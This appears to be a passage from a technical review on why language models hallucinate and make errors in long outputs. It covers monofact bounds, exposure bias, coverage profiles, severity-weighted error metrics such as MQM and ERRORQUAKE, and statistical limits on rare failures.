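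Kalai and Vempala explained in 2023 how a model's tendency to invent facts depends on whether those facts follow patterns. One of their examples reports that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because reviewers had praised it. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a model that writes such sentences unprompted will nearly always describe events that never happened. If half of all such reports in the training data occur only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it generates. The figure would be lower if some people ate the same lunch every day, because a model could learn their habits.

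This earlier version had no prompts or abstentions and allowed at most one fact per document. Its bound was the share of facts seen exactly once (monofacts), minus miscalibration and two usually small terms. It also assumed that no unseen claim was far more likely than the rest. It measured calibration over facts instead of tokens, because trigram models are well calibrated over tokens but still produce mostly gibberish.

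### Experiments with repeated facts

The most direct test is in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), which controlled how often each fact was repeated in the training data. Miao and Kearns trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of monofacts (facts that appear only once in the training data) rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50%.

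The models made only about half as many errors as the monofact rate alone would suggest. The bound permits this if miscalibration accounts for the difference, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the monofact rate. The experiment supports the direction of the relationship, but it shows that δ can be large even in a simple model trained by counting. Miao and Kearns found no stable formula for turning the inequality into a prediction, because the coefficients varied with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

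They then tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately making calibration worse. They fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies, and in some runs repeated 5% of the training examples ten times during the last third of training. In T5-Small, with a monofact rate of about 28%, hallucination in freely generated biographies fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about where it was before the repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly while hallucination stayed high, which fits the theory that the loss favours prediction over truthful generation.

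The treatment had mixed results in two sizes of GPT-2, which has the same decoder-only design as most current language models. Repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, but repeating them early reduced it by 8 to 10%. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two architectures respond differently to repetition. Kalai and colleagues regard the study as largely corroborating their theory. It does support the link between hallucination and monofacts, but the GPT-2 runs show that adding miscalibration reduces hallucination only if it moves probability away from errors.

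Evidence from large models is less direct. In the coding part of *HalluHard*, all the models hallucinated least in Python, one of the most widely used programming languages. This may be because Python was more common in their training data, but the languages and their tasks also differ in other ways.

### Escaping the bound by saying less

The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, passes arithmetic to a calculator and answers everything else with "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but its δ is large because people write about far more than its database covers. After pretraining, a language model no longer has to match the distribution of text, so developers can train it to say "I don't know" more often. Many models still guess, partly because of tests that give no credit for abstaining.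 In November 2025, for example, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong expansion of the abbreviation "PGGB".

A model can be honest and still have a large δ, because δ compares the model with human-written text, which is a poor guide to what the model has learned. For example, a model that abstains whenever it is unsure may report its confidence accurately and still be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

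This escape reduces breadth, the range of true things a system can say. Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained on repeated examples may bring up the repeated facts too often. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study the conflict between avoiding errors and keeping breadth in a more abstract setting that does not assume calibration. The correct strings form an infinite set, and a learner knows only that this set is one of a list of candidates. It sees random samples from the set and must produce new members. The learner is consistent if, as the sample grows, the chance that it can output anything incorrect falls to zero. It has breadth if the chance that it can output every correct string it has not yet seen rises to one.

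Consistency alone is achievable. As Kalavasis and colleagues recount, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any countable list of candidates, there is an algorithm that eventually produces only new, correct strings. This was surprising because work by Gold and Angluin in the 1960s and 1970s had shown that identifying the true candidate is impossible for most lists. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm loses breadth as it runs, and they left open whether that loss was necessary.

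Suppose, for example, that the correct strings are either all the whole numbers or all but one, and the learner doesn't know which. It can become consistent by always naming a number larger than any it has seen, because it will eventually pass the excluded number, if there is one, and make no errors after that. But it will never name the smaller numbers it skipped. To include those without risking an error, it would have to distinguish an excluded number from one that hasn't appeared yet, which it can't do from any finite number of correct examples alone.

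Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for most lists of candidates, no learner in a large class that includes next-token predictors can achieve both consistency and breadth. If the learner also receives negative examples, meaning strings labelled as incorrect, it can achieve both for any countable list. In the example, the forbidden number would eventually appear with that label. The researchers suggest that feedback in post-training may therefore be crucial, although their result assumes an endless supply of correctly labelled strings.

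Their definition of consistency is stricter than practical use requires. The softmax gives every token some probability, so a model that samples from its unaltered probabilities can always produce an error. Kalai and Vempala had already remarked that this possibility matters little if the probability is tiny, and that research should study the error rate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows a learner to make errors forever, as long as they stay below a given rate. Raising the permitted rate lets learners succeed on strictly more collections of languages, but for some collections no learner succeeds at any permitted rate.

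### Errors of equal weight

All these results count errors without weighting them by severity. A birthday found in only one obituary and a drug interaction found in only one case report count equally toward the singleton rate, and the error rate adds up the probabilities of all wrong answers, however harmful each would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not distinguish between errors of different magnitudes. In the 2026 version, they note that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the maximum load of a lift, and that overstating the load is especially bad.

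Suppose the training text does not give the maximum load of a certain lift, and ten values are equally plausible. A calibrated model gives each value a probability of 10%, so it is wrong 90% of the time and overstates the load 45% of the time. A system that always named the lowest value would be wrong just as often but would never overstate the load. The two are equally bad by the theorem's measure, but likelihood training strongly favours the calibrated guess, because a model with all its probability on the lowest value would have infinite loss whenever the text gave another.

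## Does a lower loss mean fewer failures in long outputs?

A proof or a computer program may take thousands of tokens, and one mistake can make the whole output wrong. Interconnects compares this to chip manufacturing, which takes hundreds or thousands of steps. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 36.8% of the chips work (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.368). At 99.99% per step, about 90% work. By the same arithmetic, a model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time would complete a 1,000-token task correctly only 36.8% of the time.

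On this view, a small reduction in loss can prevent many failures. If a model gives the only right token a probability of 99.9% at every step, its loss is 0.0010 nats per token and it gets a 1,000-token output right 37% of the time. Raising the probability to 99.99% lowers the loss by 0.0009 nats per token, to 0.0001, and raises the success rate to 90%.

By the same arithmetic, if each token is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, an output of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this pessimistic argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in 2023 described models that generate one token at a time as "doomed".

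### Which errors compound?

Arbuzov and colleagues object that the formula treats all tokens alike. They distinguish "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. With k key tokens, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on all others. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens depended on distant context.

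Concentrating the errors in fewer places does not by itself make the output more reliable. Suppose that 1,000 tokens have an average error rate of 0.1%, and that all the errors fall on 90 key tokens. Each key token then has an error rate of 1.1%, and the chance of a correct output is still about 37%. The chance is higher only if many of the errors originally counted were harmless, such as an odd choice of synonym. Arbuzov and colleagues also suppose that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the output. The chance of a correct output would then fall more slowly with length, but if key tokens stay at 9% of the text, it still falls exponentially. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

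A stronger objection is that models can correct themselves. If a model makes a mistake that would ruin the output at 0.1% of tokens, but later fixes nine out of ten of these mistakes, the effective error rate is 0.01%, and the success rate over 1,000 tokens is back to about 90%.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the assumption of independence more directly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 about 200,000 prompts from eight repetitive tasks with one right answer, such as reversing a list. The formula for independent errors did not fit the results well. They suggest that small inaccuracies build up in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, and that the output goes wrong once their total crosses a threshold. This gives a curve with two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions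 in which the model can plausibly err. When q is 2, the curve simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares it with independent errors, with both set to 50% accuracy at a length of 100.

| Task length | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
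| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Dependence between errors therefore does not always help. In this example, the model does better than the simple formula predicts on short tasks but worse at a length of 200. The curve fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely on one. A version that assumes uncorrelated inaccuracies in attention fitted about as well, so the results are evidence against a constant, independent error rate per token but do not establish what should replace it. The results also come from tasks in which nearly every token matters, which is not true of an essay.

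A reader's comment on the Interconnects article points out that a 1% error rate could come from random noise, from occasional hard steps or from one particular ability that the model lacks. The cause matters when a model can retry a task. A model that fails 63% of its tasks because of random noise has a 37% chance of success on each new attempt at any task, whereas one that fails them because it lacks an ability may always succeed on 37% of the tasks and never on the others.

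Arbuzov and colleagues argue that errors often differ between attempts. They cite an experiment in which taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. This result is compatible with independent errors, though they think otherwise. If each attempt has a 37% chance of being right and the wrong answers are scattered, the right answer will usually still be the most common.

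### Exposure bias and drifting text

Errors would accumulate over a long output even if each mistake had no effect on later tokens. Exposure bias, which comes from training a model only on text it is given and not on text it generates, makes this worse. A small mistake in the model's output can produce a context unlike any in the training data. The model's predictions are less accurate there, so another mistake becomes more likely.

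*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports signs of this in the models of the time. It measures a model's uncertainty about each next word as perplexity, the exponential of the average uncertainty in nats, which is roughly the number of plausible choices. A model that matched human text exactly would have the same perplexity on its own text as on human text. Instead, the models' perplexity on their own text rose as the text got longer. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 in its own long generations. For an LSTM, an older type of network, the figures were 58.3 and 93.1.

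Braverman and colleagues also proved that a low loss does little to rule this out. If a model's KL divergence averages ε nats per token, the gap between its loss on human text and its uncertainty on its own text can grow roughly as √(εT) over T tokens. Even a divergence of 1/T per token, which would be a very good fit for a long text, is too large for this bound to guarantee anything.

The drift persists in larger models. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a passage, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. In articles and stories, the gap between entropy and loss scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05, so a model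 ten times as large had a gap about 11% smaller. In code, the exponent was about −0.3, which halves the gap for the same increase in size.

Their explanation relies on items that occur only once in training, which also determine the bound on invented facts. A model may generate such an item but has hardly learned what should follow it, so the text after it goes wrong. Suppose the i-th most common item has frequency proportional to 1/iᵃ. After m training examples, the chance of generating an item seen only once is then proportional to m^(1/a − 1). In ordinary text a is close to 1, so this chance hardly falls as the training data grows. In the code dataset a is about 1.5, so the chance falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of m. The measured exponents are close to these predictions, but Cao and colleagues say that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

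Larger models have a lower loss, so these results show that the loss can fall while the drift in ordinary text stays almost the same. However, entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, not how many errors it contains, and unpredictable text can still be correct.

Chatbots nevertheless write long, coherent answers because developers usually alter the base model's probabilities. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and lowering the temperature both reduced the entropy of generated text and raised the loss on human text. Developers can therefore make long outputs more stable if they accept a higher loss. The outputs also become less diverse, and some of the largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy, which tends to make text repetitive.

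This trade-off may be avoidable in principle. Cao and colleagues describe a procedure that lowers the probability of tokens likely to lead to high-entropy continuations. They prove that it can match the entropy to the loss without raising the loss, if other models can predict the future entropy accurately. The procedure is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. Energy-based fine-tuning, from Jelassi and colleagues, is another response to exposure bias.

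### When does length matter in theory?

Researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert, studied the same problem before it arose in language models. Suppose a car copies a human driver and has a 0.1% chance of leaving the road at each step, after which it never gets back. On average, it spends about 5 steps off the road in a 100-step drive and about 19 in a 200-step drive. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off the road, because the car has twice as many chances to leave and, on average, about twice as many steps remaining when it does.

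*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this growth can be avoided by minimising the logarithmic loss, which for language models is cross-entropy. The result assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, that the same parameters are used at every step, and that the total score for an output has a fixed range. Under these assumptions, the amount of training data needed for a given quality does not depend on length. Although longer examples give the model more chances to make mistakes, they also give it more steps to learn from.

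Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the guarantee for language models. Given M candidate models and n training outputs, the trained model satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 × log(M/δ) / n

where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions over whole outputs differ. On any quality scale from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at most D below that of real text. With 1,000 candidates and a million training outputs, D is at most 0.005 with 99% probability, whether the outputs have ten tokens or 10,000.

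Foster and colleagues found that, as predicted, the copy's normalised performance did not get worse as the task got longer in tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Performance was also largely independent of length in small text-generation experiments, though those results were less clear. The theory has exceptions. Quadratic growth can be unavoidable if the expert acts partly at random, as human writers do, and the score adds up over steps instead of having a fixed range.

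The guarantee fails if no setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution, just as no trigram model could fit both "her mind" and "his mind". Suppose, for example, that each prompt has one correct output of 1,000 tokens, and that training can produce only one of two imperfect models. The patchy model is perfect except on one prompt in 1,000, where it gives every correct token a probability of 10%. The noisy model gives every correct token a probability of 99.8% on all prompts.

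| | Patchy model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per output (nats) | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Share of outputs with an error | 0.1% | 86% |

Likelihood training favors the noisy model, which has the lower loss because the patchy model's loss on its one bad prompt is very large. However, the noisy model fails 860 times as often as the patchy model.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, cross-entropy training on outputs of length H returns a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution is about H times that of the best available model, even with unlimited data. For example, if the best available model has a squared distance of 0.0001, training on 1,000-token outputs can return a model with a squared distance of around 0.1. They call this effect error amplification.

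They also show that changing the loss on each token cannot remove the problem in general. For any objective that sums per-token losses, there are cases in which the error grows at least in proportion to the output length H. This result has limited practical importance because the proof uses models that, unlike transformers, have separate parameters for each position, and because the best model's squared distance from the truth is only 2^(−H). At a length of 1,000, even 1,000 times that is negligible.

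The ρ-estimator avoids the growth by judging whole outputs. It compares every pair of candidate models by the ratio of the probabilities they give to each training output, and it limits how much any one output can count. In the invented example, it would choose the patchy model because the one bad prompt in 1,000 could no longer outweigh the others. But searching over all pairs of large neural networks is impractical. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the dependence on length, even for a simple class of models. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm could reduce the growth to, say, the square root of H. For a vocabulary of only two tokens, they give a method that learns the sequence in chunks of K tokens and reduces the factor from H to H/K, but its computing time rises steeply with K.

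Real language models probably fall between the cases that the two theories describe. They cannot represent all human text exactly, as Huang and colleagues' experiments with small models suggest, so the guarantee from Foster and colleagues does not strictly apply. The results of Rohatgi and colleagues describe worst cases, which may be far from typical.

### The coverage profile

A model that usually fails may still succeed on some attempts, and later training can build on those successes. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask when pretraining produces a model for which this works. With P for the true distribution over whole outputs and Q for the model's, they define the coverage profile as

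Cov_N = probability that P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ≥ N

where x is a prompt and y is a real output drawn from P. It is the share of real outputs to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability. Despite the name, a low value is good.

If a proof has a true probability of 50% and the model assigns it 1%, the ratio is 50. The model therefore misses the proof at N = 10 but covers it at N = 100. In 100 attempts, the model has a 63% chance of producing the proof at least once.

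The KL divergence for whole outputs is the average of the logarithm of this ratio. The coverage profile is the tail of the same distribution, meaning the share of outputs for which the logarithm is at least log N. Chen and colleagues prove that for N greater than e (about 2.72),

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

At a divergence of 2 nats, the bound allows the model to miss up to 55% of real outputs at N = 100 and up to 24% at N = 10,000. The divergence usually grows with output length, so the bound suggests that the number of attempts must grow exponentially with length.

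Whether that many are needed depends on how the divergence is spread. The noisy model gives each right output a probability of 13.5%, so it covers all of them from N = 8. If the outputs were twice as long, it would need N = 55, so the required N does grow exponentially for this model. The patchy model misses one output in 1,000 at N = 10. Doubling the length doubles its divergence, but it still misses only one in 1,000 at N = 10.

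Coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is infinite. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.001, and a model sets its probability of heads to the frequency in its training data. Heads has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 training tosses. If it never appears, the model assigns it zero probability and the divergence is infinite. But heads makes up only 0.1% of real tosses, so Cov_N is 0.001. A more common outcome would almost certainly have appeared in training, and the model would have assigned it a reasonable probability.

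Chen and colleagues show that likelihood training favours good coverage more generally. If a model gives a training output at most 1/N of its true probability, its loss on that output is at least log N nats higher than the true distribution's. If it did this for many outputs, its total loss would be too high for it to be the best fit. The resulting guarantee doesn't depend directly on output length, as KL divergence does, but it assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution and that training finds the exact best fit. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for adjusting parameters in small steps, coverage can still get worse as outputs get longer. In a simplified class of models, Chen and colleagues removed this dependence by limiting the size of each update.

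They tested the effect of length on transformers trained to find paths through networks of 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the networks, only one path was valid, and the models learned these networks quickly. Another 5% required a rule too hard to learn from the available examples. At the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to path length, but coverage was about the same at all three lengths. As with the patchy model, the longer paths added to the divergence on examples the model was already missing.

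### When the loss improves and coverage worsens

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave each network four valid paths, of which the training data used only one. The data followed one rule for choosing the path in 90% of the networks and the opposite rule in the other 10%. A calculation over half of the nodes could reveal which rule applied, but it was too hard for the model to learn during this training. The KL divergence fell throughout the run, while coverage improved at first and then got worse.

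We can see why in a simplified version where the model gives all its probability to the two paths that the rules would pick but can't determine which rule applies. Early in training, it gives each path a probability of 50%. Later it learns that one rule is more common and gives that rule's path 90% and the other 10%.

| | Early model (50/50) | Later model (90/10) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
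| Wrong on a single attempt | 50% | 18% |
| Wrong on all of ten attempts | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| Coverage profile at N = 5 | 0 | 0.10 |

The later model has half the divergence of the earlier one and is much better for a user who sees only one answer. With ten attempts, however, it fails about 35 times as often as the earlier model, because it almost never uses the rarer rule. In the real experiment, KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well when the number of attempts was small, but coverage predicted it better when the number was large.

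Developers who plan to sample many answers or to continue with reinforcement learning may therefore want an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. They can't compute the coverage profile directly because the true distribution is unknown, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints. For each checkpoint, a program counts the held-out outputs to which a rival checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability. It repeats the count for every rival and selects the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest.

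In the simplified example with N = 3, the later model never gives a correct path three times as much probability as the early one, since 0.9 is only 1.8 times 0.5. In the 10% of networks that follow the rarer rule, the early model gives the correct path five times as much probability as the later one does. The tournament therefore selects the early model, whereas choosing by loss would select the later one. In the path-finding experiment, the tournament also found checkpoints that did better over many attempts than the one with the lowest KL divergence. These were small transformers on an artificial task, so the result shows that choosing by loss can select a worse model, but not how often this happens when developers train large models.

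Coverage helps explain how a base model that often fails can improve quickly in later training. If a good answer appears once in 50 attempts, a program that recognises it can select it, and reinforcement learning can make it more probable. This requires good answers in the training data and a reliable way to score them. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, but they say the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning are still unclear.

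Coverage does not measure how often a model gives bad answers, or how harmful they are. The noisy model covers every right output at N = 8, yet 86% of its outputs contain an error. The medicine-label model has even better coverage. It gives "daily" and "twice" almost exactly their true probabilities, so it covers both at N = 2, but one in 50 of its outputs is an instruction to take a tablet hourly.

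## How are the severity and frequency of errors measured?

Because neither the loss nor coverage takes account of harm, someone has to read a model's outputs and grade what is wrong with them.

### Marking errors and adding them up

Machine translation has a well-developed scheme for measuring errors, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Professional translators compare a translation with the original and highlight each error. They give each one a category, such as mistranslation or punctuation, and a severity. Under the instructions reproduced in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), an error is minor if the wording could be better or more natural, and major if it seriously changes the meaning or makes the text difficult to read or less usable.

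The translators mark errors instead of scoring the translation themselves. A formula then computes the score by adding up the errors' weights, which come from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021).

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (output that does not amount to a translation) | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |

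A punctuation error that changes the meaning, such as leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma", counts as major and gets the full 5 points. Scores for a segment, usually a sentence or short passage, run from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst, according to *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023). A segment's final score is the average over the translators who marked it.

Suppose one translation of a medicine leaflet contains five awkward phrases, while another reads perfectly but tells the patient to take a tablet hourly instead of daily. If each awkward phrase counts as 1 point and the dosage error counts as 5, both translations score 5, so readers can't tell from the total which one is dangerous.

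The tie also depends on the weights. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, and the MQM standard recommends 10. At 10, the dangerous leaflet scores twice as badly as the awkward one, but at 1 it scores five times better. Many versions of MQM add a "critical" level for the worst errors. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because its definition often depends on context and they expected translators to disagree about it. The translation company Unbabel kept it, and *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) gives its weights as 1, 5 and 10. Any set of weights is a judgment about how many awkward phrases are as bad as one wrong dose. Publishing the number of errors at each level next to the total would let readers apply their own weights. The individual marks also help with training because they show which words were wrong.

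### Do graders agree?

Translators often disagree about what is wrong with a translation. For the 2022 round of WMT, a yearly comparison of translation systems, 11 professional translators marked the English–German and Chinese–English output. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English between MQM annotators, where 1 would be perfect. This agreement is low, but clearly higher than when people give a single overall score.

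*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan et al., October 2026) measured separately whether annotators found an error and how severely they graded it. Three experts from a pool of 35 professional translators marked the errors in each of 600 English–Russian translations, using a five-level scale on which levels 4 and 5 are major. When one expert had marked a major error, another marked overlapping text 65% of the time, and graded it level 3 or higher 54% of the time. The second expert therefore graded about one in six of the major errors they found at level 1 or 2. Language models showed the same pattern. Of the major errors, GPT-5.4 found 75% but graded only 61% at level 3 or higher, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 72% but graded only 57% that high.

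Popov and colleagues conclude that both people and models underrate major errors. But part of the gap would appear even without bias, because the comparison starts from errors that one expert graded as severe. Some of those grades will have been too high, so a second grader will tend to give lower ones. The result better supports the conclusion that a single grader, human or machine, is unreliable about severity.

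Error counts can also depend on how long graders spend on each segment. The experts took a median of 14 minutes per segment, while annotators in WMT's 2025 English–Russian campaign took about 68 seconds and marked only 27% of the major errors that the experts had marked. A low error count may therefore mean only that the grader worked quickly. Popov and colleagues estimate that one expert pass over 10,000 segments costs about $49,000, compared with $20 to $385 for a single language model.

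Graders also need a definition of harm. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) grades errors in text that software has read from images. It scores each error from 0 to 1, with higher scores for errors that are harder for a reader to notice and repair. "Imbroving" for "improving" gets 0.25 because anyone can see what the word should be. Moving a meeting from 3pm to 8pm also changes one character, but it gets 1 because nothing in the sentence reveals the mistake.

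The usual measure in this field, the character error rate, divides the number of single-character edits needed to correct a text by the length of the correct version. Nguyen and Zang replace each edit with its severity:

weighted error rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_q) / m

where s₁ to s_q are the severities of the q edits and m is the number of characters. A language model supplies the severities. In one line of 35 characters with six edits, the ordinary rate is 6/35, or 0.171. The severities add up to only 1.90, so the weighted rate is 0.054.

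The weights were most useful for finding the worst errors. Nguyen and Zang sorted individual edits by the severity the model assigned them and compared the top 10% with the 10% that readers considered worst. In English, Vietnamese and Chinese, the model's selection contained 81% to 92% as much damage as the readers' selection. For whole transcriptions, an unweighted count that ignored capitals, spaces and punctuation matched readers' ratings at least as well as the weighted rate did. This may be because transcriptions with many errors usually have many severe ones.

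The weighted rate matched readers' preferences better than the ordinary character error rate did on pairs of transcriptions chosen because the two rates disagreed. It picked the transcription readers preferred in 71% of English pairs and 78% of Chinese pairs, compared with 58% and 60% for the ordinary rate. In Vietnamese the two did about equally well. Readers had studied the same definition of severity beforehand, so their choices show that the model applies the definition as people do, but not that the definition is the right one.

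### A severity scale for factual answers

*ERRORQUAKE*, a June 2026 paper by independent researcher Jason Wang, applies a severity scale to answers to factual questions. Wang asked 21 open-weight models 10,000 questions on subjects such as law, history and finance. Other language models graded the answers from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A correct answer gets 0, the wrong year for a major event gets 2, and an answer whose central claim is wrong gets 3. A largely invented answer, such as a description of a court case that never took place, gets 4.

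Wang summarises each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes, which become rarer as they get stronger. If N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, then

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

where a reflects the total number of errors and the slope b how quickly they become rarer. Each additional point of severity divides the number of errors by 10 to the power of b. A low b therefore means that the count falls slowly as severity rises.

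The paper's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both have an error rate of 0.586. Their slopes are 0.655 and 1.122, so with each added point of severity, the number of errors should fall by a factor of 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral. The paper's counts do not show DeepSeek making many more high-severity errors than Ministral, even though the slopes seem to imply that it does.

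| Severity | DeepSeek-V3.2, errors per million questions | Ministral-14B, errors per million questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |

Ministral makes more errors than DeepSeek at three of these levels and almost the same number at the fourth. These figures come from a set of about 4,000 questions, so 4,261 and 4,260 each represent 17 answers. The slope is misleading because it measures how quickly errors become rarer above a cutoff, not how many there are, and the fitting procedure chooses the cutoff separately for each model. On the full 10,000 questions, it fitted DeepSeek's slope to all errors of 0.5 or more but Ministral's only to those of 2.5 or more, so the two slopes describe different parts of the scale.

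Other models show more clearly that two models can have similar error rates but make different numbers of severe errors. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B have error rates of 0.607 and 0.592, but Llama makes 9,750 errors of severity 3 or more per million questions and Qwen makes 3,252. Wang compared such counts directly and found 58 pairs of models with similar error rates that differed significantly in how many severe errors they made.

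The accuracy of these counts depends on the accuracy of the grades. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, a single model judge scored 0.37, the average of two judges scored 0.55, and a single human rater scored 0.66. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges caught every error that a person graded at 2.5 or more. But fewer than one in five of the answers the judges placed at that level belonged there, so the counts of severe errors per million are probably much too high.

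Wang set eight criteria in advance and reports that the results met three. One failed criterion was that models keep their ranking by slope on a coarser scale. With five levels instead of nine, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original. Another was that mild errors predict severe ones. Wang used errors on easy questions to forecast the number of severe errors on hard questions. The forecast came within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and was too low for the other 17. Developers therefore cannot use this method to estimate severe errors from mild ones.

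The finding about model size also depends on the cutoff. With the default cutoffs, larger models had lower slopes (correlation −0.56), which Wang interprets to mean that catastrophic errors make up a growing share of the errors that remain. With the cutoff fixed at 1.5 for all models, the correlation reverses to +0.84.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It describes 1,250 questions in each of eight fields, divided into five difficulty levels of 100 questions, which would make only 500 per field. (Eight fields of 500 would give the 4,000 questions of an earlier version.) It also reports that, by human scoring, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models have similar error rates but clearly different slopes. However, the human study it describes covers 519 answers from 15 models, which form only 105 pairs, and about 35 answers per model are too few to estimate a slope precisely. The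 paper mentions human scores for 186,521 answers, but the appendix it refers to presents results from model judges. The model judges' scores give 31 such pairs, which is the safer figure.

### When a test finds no failures

Neither DeepSeek nor Ministral gave an answer of severity 4 to any of the 4,000 questions, but this doesn't mean that they never do. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned doctors against the same inference in 1983.

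We can still put a limit on the rate. If a model fails with probability r on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 is −log 0.05 ≈ 2.996, rounded. For 4,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 750 failures per million. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the exact number of failure-free trials needed to rule out a failure rate of ε at this confidence level, which is log 0.05 / log(1 − ε), rounded up.

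| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. Some standard methods don't show this uncertainty. A bootstrap, for example, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that if those results contain no failures, neither do the resamples, so the interval runs from zero to zero.

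The rule assumes that the test prompts resemble those of real users and that graders notice every failure. If graders notice only 65% of failures, about the rate at which Popov and colleagues' experts found each other's major errors, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 trials with no observed failures. Even when the limit is valid, a service with a million requests a day could pass a test of 3,000 trials and still fail nearly 1,000 times a day.

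### Estimating and forecasting rare failures

Some researchers try to avoid such large tests by steering the sampling towards failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many responses in parallel and periodically shift computation to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the failure, judging by the model's internal activations. In this kind of sampling, each copy of an unfinished response carries only part of the original's weight, so the extra copies do not inflate the estimate. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling gives on safety-related tasks.

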